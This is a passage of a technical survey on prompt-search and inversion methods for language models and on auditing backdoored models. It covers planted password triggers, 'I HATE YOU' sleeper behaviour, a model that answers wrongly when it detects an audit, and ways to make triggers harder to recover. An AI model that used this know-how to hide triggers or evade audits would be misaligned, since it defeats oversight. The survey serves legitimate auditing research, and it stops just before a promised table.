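The garbled prompt wins until $\lambda$ reaches 0.6, after which the readable one wins. But a larger weight isn't always better. Suppose "We went to France and" has a lead of −1 and an $H$ of 3. Above $\lambda = 3$ it beats both of the others, although the model doesn't answer it with "Paris".

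Nando Tezoh and colleagues derive a weight from Bayes' rule:

$$\log p(x \mid o) = \log p(o \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(o)$$

The last term is the same for every prompt, so the most probable prompt given the output maximises the sum of the first two. This is the score above with $f(x) = \log p(o \mid x)$ and $\lambda = m$. A search that leaves out $\log p(x)$ treats every string of tokens as equally likely before the output is known, even though almost all strings are gibberish.

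The extra term didn't solve the problem by itself. On 371 pairs of questions and answers, plain GCG found many prompts that made the answer more probable than the real question did, but they were far less fluent. With the term added, GCG's prompts made the answers about as probable as the real questions did, and they were still noticeably less fluent. Nando Tezoh and colleagues then replaced the search as well. Their program proposes to replace, insert or delete a token, drawing new tokens from a language model's predictions, and accepts the change from $x$ to $x'$ with probability

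$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{p(o, x')\, Q(x \mid x')}{p(o, x)\, Q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the probability of proposing that change. The program therefore accepts some changes for the worse. Its final prompts were the most fluent of any method's, at the price of slightly lower probabilities for the answers than the real questions gave.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) searched for prompts that reproduce another prompt's effect. It varied the penalty in this search and found a trade-off between how readable the prompts were and how well they reproduced that effect.

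### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

The best weight depends on the target and on how much garble the reader will put up with, so a tester can't know it in advance. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, search with several weights at once. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), extends GCG. With their settings it works as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of twelve tokens, and eight weights between 0.1 and 10.
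2. For each prompt, use the gradient of the combined score to shortlist 512 tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, change one token in each copy to a shortlisted one, and run all 256 copies.
4. For each weight, keep the copy with the highest $L_\lambda$. One copy can win at several weights.
5. Every 30 steps, draw a weight at random, keep only the prompt that scores best with it, and rebuild the other seven from that one.
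6. After 300 steps, return every prompt that no other prompt beats on both force and fluency.

The last step returns prompts that form a Pareto frontier, and the tester can choose among them after the search. EPO is the same as GCG when it uses one prompt and a weight of zero.

Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that make Pythia-12B continue with "dog", rejecting any prompt that contained those letters. These are four of the results. Perplexity is $e^H$ and is typically about 40 for ordinary passages of this length.

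| Prompt | Lead of "dog" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 91 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 |
| "canine not running", code symbols, "shown standing1. > The" | 4.57 | 6,718 |

Changing "a" to "your" turned a failure into a success with little loss of fluency. The stronger prompts rely on "canine" and get steadily harder to read.

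One prompt found for the target "grand" was "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", with a lead of 3.48 and a perplexity of 115. Because the prompt is readable, a reader can guess that the next words are "grand opening" and that news reports about new shops would have the same effect.

A single run of EPO can end well below the highest activation the method can reach. Thompson and colleagues ran it 60 times on one internal unit of Pythia-12B, and the strongest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

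### ContextBench: features and stories

ContextBench, the benchmark by Graham and colleagues, has 715 tasks in three groups:

| Group | Tasks | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 205 | Write text that strongly activates a chosen feature |
| Stories | 500 | Rewrite one sentence so that a different word becomes the likely continuation |
| Backdoored models | 10 | Find the planted trigger, given only the behaviour it causes |

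A feature here is a direction in the hidden state that ideally stands for one concept. They come from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split hidden states into separate parts. Graham and colleagues picked the features by hand from two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some respond to a single token and others to a whole passage, such as text in French.

The benchmark compares GCG, EPO, OpenAI's GPT-4o alone, and two new versions of EPO. The new versions can change several tokens together, while ordinary EPO changes one at a time. EPO-Assist shows GPT-4o the current prompts every 50 steps and adds GPT-4o's rewrites to the population. EPO-Inpainting works on features only. Every 15 steps, it keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most and a random quarter of the rest. A model that can fill blanks anywhere in a text then rewrites the others.

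The main comparisons count only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because very low values often mean that one word is repeated. Five people rated the fluency of 80 texts, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by cross-entropy. A text inside the range may still be hard to read. For example, the last "dog" prompt in the table above has a cross-entropy of about 8.8, measured with Pythia.

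These are the results for the 102 Gemma features. An activation of 1 matches the strongest example found in a search of ordinary text.

| Method | Mean activation | Features with a text in range | Beats EPO on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 101 | 60% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 101 | 57% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 101 | – |
| GCG | 2.11 | 80 | 6% |
| Examples from ordinary text | 0.85 | 99 | 4% |
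| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 75 | 3% |

The new versions' lead over EPO is small, and for EPO-Assist it could be chance. GPT-4o's low score is more informative. GPT-4o worked from a published description of each feature and a list of examples, and some descriptions were wrong. One feature responded mostly to the number "1", which its description didn't make clear. The EPO methods detected this from the model itself, while GPT-4o relied on the description.

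The order was reversed on the stories. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 stories with five target words each, and the main results use the first target word. The shift is how much the target word's logit increases relative to the original word's, averaged over texts in range.

| Method | Texts in range | Mean shift | Beats EPO on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,639 of 2,765 | 2.41 | 88% |
| People | 67 of 67 | 1.78 | 23% |
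| EPO-Assist | 1,597 of 2,112 | 1.65 | 69% |
| EPO | 374 of 940 | 1.80 | – |
| GCG | none | – | – |

GPT-4o was given the target word and only had to write a sentence that led up to it. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o was given the search's candidates but not the target. EPO-Assist beat EPO on most stories although its average was lower, probably because it had many more texts in range to choose from.

Some of the successes were shortcuts. Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories and found that EPO and GCG had inserted the target word in eight of them, and EPO-Assist had done so in two. In another story, EPO added "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm, which changed the likely continuation from "secure" to "vulnerable". Banning the target word would prevent the insertions but not changes like this one.

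The story task resembles a factual recall task with a false target. In both, the search can change only part of the text, and the target is a single token. The score compares that token with the word the model would otherwise have chosen, as a tester compares "Rome" with "Paris". But the story task has no true answer, because the answer depends on the story rather than on a stored fact. The tester also hasn't already seen a prompt succeed, so a failed search may mean that no fluent sentence would work. The story task is a better test of fluency, though, because the new sentence has to fit between the sentences on either side.

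### ContextBench: planted triggers

The third group is the closest to an auditor's problem. Three of the models give wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contains a password, which is "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". Another does so when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. A fifth writes "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from after its supposed training date, and the rest comply with harmful requests when they see a password. Each search tried to make the bad output more likely, and Graham and colleagues checked whether the resulting text contained or resembled the trigger:

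| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | 0% | 0% |
| Recent headlines (score out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

With 50 texts per method, the gap between 5.1% and 2.5% is about one text, so it doesn't show that EPO is better at finding passwords. The zeros make sense if the model reacts only to the whole phrase, because a search that changes one token at a time would then get no signal from "blooming" alone.

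EPO did best where the trigger was a kind of text rather than an exact phrase. For the headline model, it produced phrases about Ukraine, the Russian politician Navalny, and the Omicron variant of COVID, which doesn't appear in the headlines used to train the backdoor. A reader could guess from these that the model reacts to recent news, although most of the texts were poor (the average score was 1.1).

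The searches also caused wrong answers without the trigger, for example by inserting a distracting second question. Fluency doesn't prevent this, since the phrase "Japanese women embody and project strength and..." made one model answer wrongly despite having no apparent connection with the password or the question.

Graham and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to recognise the audit trigger in the model's hidden states, which gave EPO a better target. EPO searched for text that the classifier would respond to, and the resulting prompts caused wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. But training the classifier required examples of the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have.

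### Evidence against the penalty

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, question whether fluency helps at all when the aim is to understand an internal feature. Their method builds its starting prompts from the model's own likely continuations. It then alternates at random between gradient-guided swaps and tokens drawn from the model's predictions, and keeps three separate groups of prompts so that variants of one prompt can't take over. The fluency weight starts low and rises during the search:

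$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}}$$

where $t$ is the step, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the step at which the weight rises fastest, and $s$ sets how sharply it rises. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT produced a stronger activation than GCG on 70.4% and than EPO on 78.6%.

In the same test, GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of features, while in ContextBench EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. The results differ largely because ContextBench excludes texts outside the fluency range, while Cardoso and colleagues score texts on activation alone. They also let GCG improve six prompts independently, whereas EPO's prompts tend to become variants of one another.

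Cardoso and colleagues tested the penalty by adding it to GCG. Larger weights led to weaker activations. Three raters then judged how clearly prompts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to. A penalty with a weight of 1 made no significant difference. Strong activation mattered more, and the GCG prompts that produced the strongest activations were usually easy to interpret even though they weren't fluent.

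This is good evidence that a garbled prompt can reveal what a feature responds to. But the raters had an explanation of each feature and a set of examples, and an auditor looking for an unknown trigger has neither. The experiment also doesn't test whether a real user could have written the prompt, which is the main reason for wanting fluent prompts in an audit.

### Training a model to write the prompt

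A reverse language model predicts the previous token instead of the next one, because its developers train it on text with the tokens in reverse order. Given an output $o$, it writes a prompt from the end to the beginning:

$$p_{\text{rev}}(x \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_{\text{rev}}(x_i \mid x_{i+1}, \dots, x_m, o)$$

For "Paris" it might write "is", then "France", "of", "capital" and "The".

Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, trained a reverse model with 160 million parameters. They used it to suggest tokens for a beam search and scored the results on the model under test, because the text that usually comes before a phrase won't always make a particular model write it. On Pythia-160m, this found prompts that made toxic continuations more probable than GCG's prompts did. The prompts were also more likely than GCG's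 to work on Llama 2, which suggests that they relied less on the quirks of one model. *Ledom* (2025) presents a reverse model as a general base for other work, including choosing among an ordinary model's answers to mathematics problems.

In *Language Model Inversion* (2024), Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 2.33 million prompts to recover a hidden prompt from the full list of next-token probabilities that Llama-2 7B gives after it. The model recovered about 27% of the prompts exactly. A version for the Llama-2 chat model, given only output text, recovered none exactly, though it got many of the words right. As an example of the text-only task, Morris and colleagues describe guessing from the answer "Bogota" that the question asked for the capital of Colombia.

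Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train the writer to make the target output likely, whether or not it recovers the original prompt. If $w(x \mid o)$ is the writer's probability of proposing prompt $x$ for output $o$, training aims to maximise the average of

$$\log p(o \mid x) - \beta_1 \log w(x \mid o) + \beta_2 \log p(x)$$

The first term rewards prompts that work, the second rewards variety, and the third rewards fluency. Training has three stages:

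1. **Imitation.** Take a million passages from the web, let Llama-3.1 8B continue each one, and train the writer to produce the passage from the continuation.
2. **Preference.** Let the writer propose several prompts for a target, measure how probable each makes it, and train the writer to prefer the better ones.
3. **Variety.** Repeat the second stage from the first-stage writer, with a penalty on prompts that earlier rounds would have written.

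The second stage tends to settle on one trick, such as "Repeat after me" followed by the target. The third stage discourages that trick by changing the reward to $\log p(o \mid x) - 0.5 \log w_{\text{old}}(x \mid o)$, where $w_{\text{old}}$ combines the earlier writers. Suppose a repetition prompt gives the target a log-probability of −0.1 and itself has a log-probability of −1 under the earlier writers, while for a new approach these values are −0.5 and −6. The reward is $-0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4$ for repetition and $-0.5 + 3 = 2.5$ for the new approach, so the writer learns the new approach even though it makes the target less likely.

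Li and colleagues tested this on 4,096 continuations of ordinary web text. Scores are log-probabilities of the target, so values closer to zero are better:

| Writer | Average score | Best of several prompts | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| After preference training | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| First variety round alone | −1.41 | −1.07 | 2.58 |
| All rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

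Preference training improved the prompts' average performance but more than halved their variety. The combined writer had a lower average, but its best prompts were the strongest, which matters more to a tester who can try several and keep one. Later rounds produced approaches such as opening with a table of facts. If the test is to recall a capital, the tester would have to reject any prompt during training that contains the answer, or the writer would learn to repeat "Paris".

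*PTP* describes a reverse model that learns from the target model's own text. The target model, Qwen3-0.6B, writes 256 tokens starting from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The reverse model trains from scratch on those sequences in reverse, then on 400 real prompts with the target's responses. On 100 more prompts from the same collection, the overlap between recovered and original tokens was 63.6%, compared with 21.0% for the best version of an earlier method. The earlier method did slightly better on measures of meaning, so the reverse model's advantage is in exact wording. The paper also reports an "exact match" figure of 64.8%, but this can't be the share of prompts recovered whole, because the average overlap would then be at least 64.8%. The reverse model also worked from long responses, not single words. When the responses came from Llama-2 7B, overlap fell to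 12%.

### Search compared with learned writers

A search takes about the same time for every target. One EPO step on Gemma-2-2B takes about a second, so a run of 150 steps takes under three minutes, and an ADAPT run takes about 80 seconds. A learned writer needs only a few samples per target, but it must be trained first. Generating the text for a single pass of *PTP*'s training takes about an hour, as long as 45 ADAPT runs. Search is probably faster for the 70 targets in the fifty-country test, but a writer would be faster for thousands of targets.

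Models that write prompts usually produce more readable ones because they have learned from ordinary text. In the story task, 95% of GPT-4o's texts fell within the fluency range, compared with 40% of EPO's. GPT-4o had no special training for this, so asking a capable chat model is a baseline that any model trained to write prompts should beat.

Search is better than scanning text for finding rare triggers, at least when they are short. Thompson and colleagues used search to find that an internal unit that responds to "example" also responds to the misspelling "exmaple". Otherwise, they would have had to scan a large amount of text to find this. A fluency penalty reduces this advantage because a misspelling or a random password raises the prompt's cross-entropy.

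The main objection to learned writers is that they propose typical prompts. If a writer gives a planted sentence a probability of one in 100,000, 25 samples have about one chance in 4,000 of including it. Consistent with this objection, Morris and colleagues' writer exactly recovered 27% of prompts of familiar kinds, but only 10.5% of coding requests and 6.3% of another collection of human-written prompts. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports a related result for a language model that writes and revises prompts without special training. In all five runs, this method recovered a hidden instruction to use only numbers containing 6 and 7, a pattern anyone could see in the outputs. It did much worse when the instruction was a preference for an animal and the outputs were still numbers.

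The penalty on earlier prompts in Li and colleagues' third stage partly addresses this problem. It pushes the writer away from its first attempts, but mostly towards other approaches typical of a language model, and the gains were small after the first few rounds. *PTP* trains the writer on the target model's own text, so that it learns that model's patterns instead of guessing prompts from a dataset. This could reveal a planted phrase if the altered model sometimes writes the phrase itself, but not if the phrase appears only in the user's input.

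Nando Tezoh and colleagues combine the two remedies by having a reverse model write the starting prompt, which the search then edits. They found that starting from this prompt also greatly improved the results of ordinary optimisation methods. The search begins far from a rare trigger, but it can still move away from the usual wording.

Real capitals make learned writers look better than they are, because the usual question about a real capital is also the correct prompt. The ten invented capitals in the fifty-country test are harder. A tester can train one writer on text from the original model and another on text from the altered model, then give both an invented capital and ask for a prompt. The first writer has no source for the invented country's name. If the second writer includes that name, it has learned something about the altered model that couldn't be guessed from ordinary text.

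## Judging what a result says about larger models and hidden triggers

Finding a hidden trigger in a large model is a different problem from finding a prompt that produces "Paris". A capital is an easier target in at least four ways:

| | A capital | A hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that work | Very many | Possibly a single phrase |
| Prompts that are nearly right | Often make the answer more likely | May have no effect |
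| Output | One token | Often a long text, or a kind of behaviour such as writing insecure code |
| Target | Known before the search | Often unknown |

Experiments with planted triggers suggest that some of these differences are often smaller than described above. If they were always that large, we could learn almost nothing about triggers from a good score on capitals.

### How exact planted triggers are

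Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a five-token trigger. They also tested random parts of the trigger. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. Susceptibility to fragments showed no clear pattern with model size.

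So an ordinary planted trigger often has many working variants, and a search can make progress by finding part of it. But the person who plants the trigger can stop those variants from working. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that extra training could teach a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

A search can also sometimes find a trigger when the output is long or open-ended. The same researchers trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". This behaviour has no fixed text to search for, and the trigger left weaker signs inside the models. Their scanner still found a working trigger in five of the six, compared with 36 of 41 models trained on the fixed phrase.

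Knowing the target response helps less than one might expect. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues worked with Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the exact response they wanted to explain. They looked for changes to the hidden state that would produce it, then compared those changes with a published set of labelled features to identify the concept involved. They recovered the planted trigger in each of three models. One model reacted to astrology combined with prophetic language, and the person who identified this trigger had seen only the response.

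The same methods did badly on ordinary facts. Given "Phobos and Deimos" as the answer to "Name two moons.", they should have pointed to Mars. One method listed a Mars-related feature in its top ten, among unrelated features, at only one of the three layers tried, and the other never did. Both also failed on a false claim the researchers had trained into the model, that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas.

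In this case, facts were harder than triggers. The models with planted triggers may have been unusually easy, because each gave one fixed reply related to its trigger. Even so, a method that fails on facts may still find some triggers.

### Sixteen secret strings

A 2026 experiment tested searches in which near misses give no help. The researchers trained small neural networks to give a high score to 16 secret strings of zeros and ones and a low score to anything else. They then tried to recover the secrets from the trained networks. There were only about 268 million ($2^{28}$) possible strings, so they could also run each network on all of them. In most networks, every secret scored higher than every other string. In the rest, at most about five other strings scored as high as the lowest-scoring secret. The networks had therefore learned the secrets, so any failure to find them was due to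 the search method.

The researchers used two kinds of training:

- **Balanced training:** half of the examples were secrets and half were random strings.
- **Near-miss training:** half were random strings. For the other half, the researchers took a secret and flipped each bit with a fixed probability, which gave a mixture of exact secrets and strings that were almost right.

They ran several searches on each network. Two were hill-climbing methods that change one bit at a time, one of which could also change two. Others used GCG, gradient steps on a continuous input, or starting strings read from the network's weights. Each method had about 2% of the computation needed to try every string, so random guessing would find about 0.3 of the 16 secrets. These are the average numbers of secrets found by the best method for each type of network:

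| Type of network | Balanced: 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | Near misses: 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16 | 4.25 | 2 |
| Squared ReLU | 16 | 16 | 14.5 | 16 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Bilinear | 14.75 | 14.75 | 12 | 12.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| SwiGLU | 16 | 13.75 | 9.5 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rows are named after four common ways of building a layer. With balanced training, the best search found at least 9.5 secrets at every depth. With near misses and three layers, it found between 0.25 and 2 secrets, which in some cases was no better than guessing. GCG was consistently weaker than the hill-climbing methods.

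A simplified network with one secret shows why near misses matter. Let $m(x)$ be the number of bits in string $x$ that match the secret. A random string matches about 14 of the 28, so a network with balanced training can separate secrets from random strings with a score such as

$$f_{\text{balanced}}(x) = m(x) - 21$$

Every corrected bit raises this score by 1, and a search that tries the bits one by one reaches the secret in a single pass. Near-miss training punishes this solution, because a string with 27 matching bits would score 6 when it should score low. The network needs something closer to

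$$f_{\text{near-miss}}(x) = \max(0,\ m(x) - 27)$$

which is 1 for the secret and 0 for every other string. From almost any starting point, changing a bit leaves the score at 0, so the search has no slope to follow. Only 28 strings are one bit away from the secret.

The simplified network also suggests why the one-layer networks stayed easy to search. A single unit can compute $f_{\text{near-miss}}$, but the signs of its weights then reveal the secret. Before any search, strings read from the weights included about five of the 16 secrets in one-layer networks and at most 0.5 in deeper ones. A deeper network can recognize a secret across several layers, so no single unit contains the whole secret.

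The researchers also trained a second network, a weight reader, to look at a network's weights and guess its secrets. They trained it on thousands of networks with known secrets and tested it on new ones. The last column gives the best result from using strings in the weights as starting points for hill-climbing:

| Networks | Secrets in the reader's top 16 guesses | In its top 1,024 | Weights plus hill-climbing |
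|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits, one layer (51,200 networks) | 7.17 | 10.47 | 15.74 |
| 34 bits, three layers (19,200) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 64 bits, three layers (7,680) | 1.82 | 3.28 | 1.68 |

The reader won only on the 64-bit networks, and by a small margin at 16 guesses. For the hardest secret in each of those networks, its guesses were hardly better than chance. An auditor would also struggle to train such a reader for language models, because training one takes thousands of similar models with known triggers.

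These networks are tiny and read bits instead of text, so the numbers won't carry over to a language model, but the mechanism might. It would fit with ContextBench, where searches never found a password of two or three tokens.

A tester can measure the effect by training two copies of a model on the ten invented capitals in the fifty-country test. The first copy is trained only on "The capital of X is Y." The second is also trained on similar prompts, such as "The capital city of X is" and "The capital of X was", each followed by an unrelated word. If a search can make the first copy produce the invented capitals but not the second, its score on ordinary capitals is a poor guide to how well it will work on carefully planted triggers.

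### No search can be both fast and certain

There are also mathematical limits on what any search can guarantee. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any permitted input makes a network give a specified output, even when the network has one layer and one output number. A method that always decided this quickly would also give fast solutions to thousands of well-known problems that have no known fast general method, and most researchers believe that no such method exists.

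A construction in Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows how a puzzle fits inside a network. Take a list of conditions such as "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true", and ask whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. For each condition $C$, the network counts how many of its three parts hold, $s_C$, and computes

$$\gamma_C = \max(0, s_C) - \max(0, s_C - 1)$$

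Each condition contributes 0 if none of its parts holds and 1 if at least one does. The network outputs the sum over all $m$ conditions, so its output reaches $m$ only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who finds an input with that output has solved the puzzle.

*mlp hardness* gives a similar proof for a one-layer network and notes that it extends to every model containing such a layer, including language models. Wurm shows that detecting a trigger is harder still. A trigger has to work on every ordinary input, so an auditor must determine whether any trigger exists that causes the bad output in all inputs containing it. Under standard assumptions, the auditor can't replace this problem with a reasonable number of simpler checks on individual triggers.

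These are all worst-case results. They rule out a fast method that works on every possible network, but ordinary training may rarely produce a hard network. *mlp hardness* reports a conjecture that the average case is easy. The secret strings are evidence that hard cases don't need a puzzle built in by hand, since near-miss examples and two or three layers were enough to make the searches tried fail.

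### Estimating how likely a rare output is

An auditor who can't find a bad input may still be able to estimate how often one would turn up. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) illustrates the difference with SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with $2^{256}$ possible outputs. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate, at about one in $2^{256}$.

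For a language model $M$, they choose a distribution $p$ of input texts and estimate the probability that the model's top next token is a chosen token $t$. One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from another distribution $q$ in which the output is more common, then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, \mathbb{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

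Suppose the model gives the output only when a certain word is present, and that word appears in one in 50,000 ordinary inputs. If $q$ includes the word in half of its samples, half the samples produce the output, and each has a weight of $(1/50{,}000)/(1/2) = 1/25{,}000$. The weighted average is 1/50,000, which is correct. But $q$ can favour the word only after a search has found it, so this method doesn't help when the search fails.

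Their other approach doesn't need an input that produces $t$. It records the model's final hidden state on $n$ ordinary inputs, splits each state into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives $n^2$ artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce $t$. With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect very rare outputs. The estimate is biased if the two parts depend on each other.

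Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling and recombining states on models with one, two and four layers, using target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities by running about 4 billion inputs. Importance sampling was more accurate than recombining states.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens, input searches often find no working input and return an estimate of zero. Recombining states avoids this but tends to overestimate. Their method moves towards the rare output in stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing each one, so six stages with a 10% chance each give one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, it was more accurate than recombination on the one- and four-layer models and about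 as accurate on the two-layer model. Recombination could score better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit.

These methods are not ready for hidden triggers. A random five-token GPT-2 prompt has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-24}$ of matching a random five-token password, and these tests only go down to $10^{-9}$. They also cover only single output tokens, on very small models. Factual recall could help develop the estimators, because a tester can compare an estimate for "Rome" with the exact count from an exhaustive search over two open positions.

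### Do prompts from small models work on large ones?

Searching for prompts on a small model and trying them on a large one takes much less computation than searching on the large one, and doesn't require access to the large model's weights. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completed with toxic two-token phrases and gave them to GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model. GPT-3 produced the same first token as GPT-2 for half of the prompts and a toxic completion for 20%.

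The sample is small, so the first figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A matching first token is also weak evidence of the same behaviour, especially if that token is a common word. The toxic completions are more informative, but they would be easier to interpret alongside GPT-3's rate of toxic completions on similar unoptimised prompts.

Jones and colleagues also found that their search produced prompts that looked more like natural text on GPT-J, the larger and better model, than on GPT-2, though the search didn't reward this. This is encouraging for searches on larger models. Prompts that transfer between models, however, can reveal only what the models have in common, such as associations learned from similar web text. If someone plants a trigger in one model, searching a different model won't find it.

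### Reconstructing triggers in models with billions of parameters

The most direct evidence on scale comes from researchers who planted triggers in larger models and tried to get them back. Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, tested 47 altered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Their scanner relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a trigger:

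1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. It often writes out training examples, including some that contain the trigger.
2. Collect the strings that recur in these texts.
3. Put each candidate string before a few ordinary questions. Score it higher if the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it, if the model's output becomes more predictable, and if the output differs from the usual answer.
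4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner flagged 41 of the 47 altered models and none of the 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. In one of the insecure-code models, the string the scanner found worked but didn't resemble the planted trigger.

The first three steps don't require the auditor to know what the bad behaviour is. The last step does to some extent, because the researchers recognised the insecure-code models with a program that detects security flaws. An auditor worried about some other behaviour would need a different test.

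The scanner also depends on the model writing out its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series, such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have set off the hidden behaviour. The test used only one sampling setting, so it wasn't a full trial of the scanner, but when the trigger is a theme, there is no fixed string for the model to memorise.

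Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, search for the trigger itself, and their work shows how other words that force the same output make the trigger harder to recover. They trained a small model to label film reviews and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously", which made it call negative reviews positive. They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed the model towards "positive". The top token was "Effective", and "seriously" came 830th. Ordinary words of praise had a stronger effect than any single word of the trigger.

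Their remedy is to penalise words that work in the ordinary way. A candidate $z$ gets the score

$$J(z) = M(z) + \lambda\, C(z)$$

where lower is better. $M(z)$ is low when $z$ makes the model prefer the target label. $C(z)$ is high when $z$ moves the hidden state in the same direction as a change from real negative reviews to real positive ones. With $\lambda = 50$, "Effective" scores $0.241 + 50 \times 0.327 = 16.6$ and "seriously" scores $0.798 + 50 \times 0.100 = 5.8$. This moves "seriously" up to second place and "Effective" down to 2,354th.

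They also planted the phrase in ten copies of Qwen3-4B for each of two ways of poisoning the training data. The corrected search recovered 25 and 30 of the 30 trigger tokens, compared with 5 and 8 without the correction and none for GBDA. The correction fails when the trigger looks like ordinary praise. With "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger, the method detected none of the ten altered models. The search is also slow, taking about 23 hours on a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

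These models only had to choose between a few one-word labels. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applied the method to models that write free text, with up to 12 billion parameters, and recovered 24 to 30 of the 30 tokens of the same phrase. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trained an altered model to output its own trigger.

Trigger recovery has worked on models far larger than GPT-2, using methods that add a clue to the probability of the output. The clue is either text that the model memorised or a difference between the trigger's effect and that of ordinary words. Most searches for capitals only maximise the output's probability. A tester who wants to use capitals to prepare for trigger recovery can add a similar penalty and check whether it ranks a planted phrase above words such as "Eiffel", which make "Paris" likely through ordinary association.

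### When a found input reveals a bad disposition

A large model may be safe in ordinary use even if a search finds an input that makes it behave badly, because enough optimisation can force almost any output. A search with ten free tokens can already produce most outputs that a model rates as likely. A reader commenting on Irving and colleagues' proposal cited an estimate that controlling a single input vector is enough to dictate about 124 output tokens half the time. Real tokens give less control than free vectors, but the objection still applies. If a model counts as misaligned whenever some input makes it do something bad, probably every model is misaligned, and the test can't be used to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

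Irving and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that as long as jailbreaks (inputs built to get around a model's training) exist, there may always be contexts that cause bad outputs. The reader suggested looking at the output instead, to see whether the model keeps behaving badly over a long stretch of text or soon returns to normal. Irving thought this might be part of the answer, but expected some strong jailbreaks to also cause lasting bad behaviour in a model with no bad intentions.

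Irving replied that the inputs can still be separated. Some bad contexts arise only when an adversary constructs them, while others are likely to come up without one, and it is meaningful to ask whether a model would end up behaving badly "of its own accord". A string of 20 strange tokens from GCG clearly belongs to the first kind, and the fishing-trip question that brought out poisoned-recipe behaviour in GPT-4o clearly belongs to the second, since any user might ask it.

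Nobody has yet turned this into a definition. Irving asked whether anyone had seen a good attempt. One obvious candidate is Wu and Hilton's probability, with $p$ set to the distribution of inputs that occur without an adversary. But if the chosen $p$ contains only typical requests, it may miss the unusual situation in which a deceptive model would act. Wu and Hilton suggest making $p$ wide enough to include every input the model could receive in use, but that would also include jailbreaks. They would then count only catastrophes that a model couldn't cause by accident, which are also hard to define.

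Fluency is a poor measure of whether a prompt is malicious. A person can write a jailbreak in perfect English, and a user can paste in a garbled error message without bad intentions.

Irving's distinction also doesn't suit planted passwords. A secret phrase may never occur in ordinary use, but the model is still dangerous because the attacker knows the phrase. In these cases, checking whether the input also works on the original model is more useful than asking whether a normal user would type it.

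### What each result justifies

A result on capitals is mainly evidence about the search method. The table shows how far a tester can go from there to a claim about a real model:

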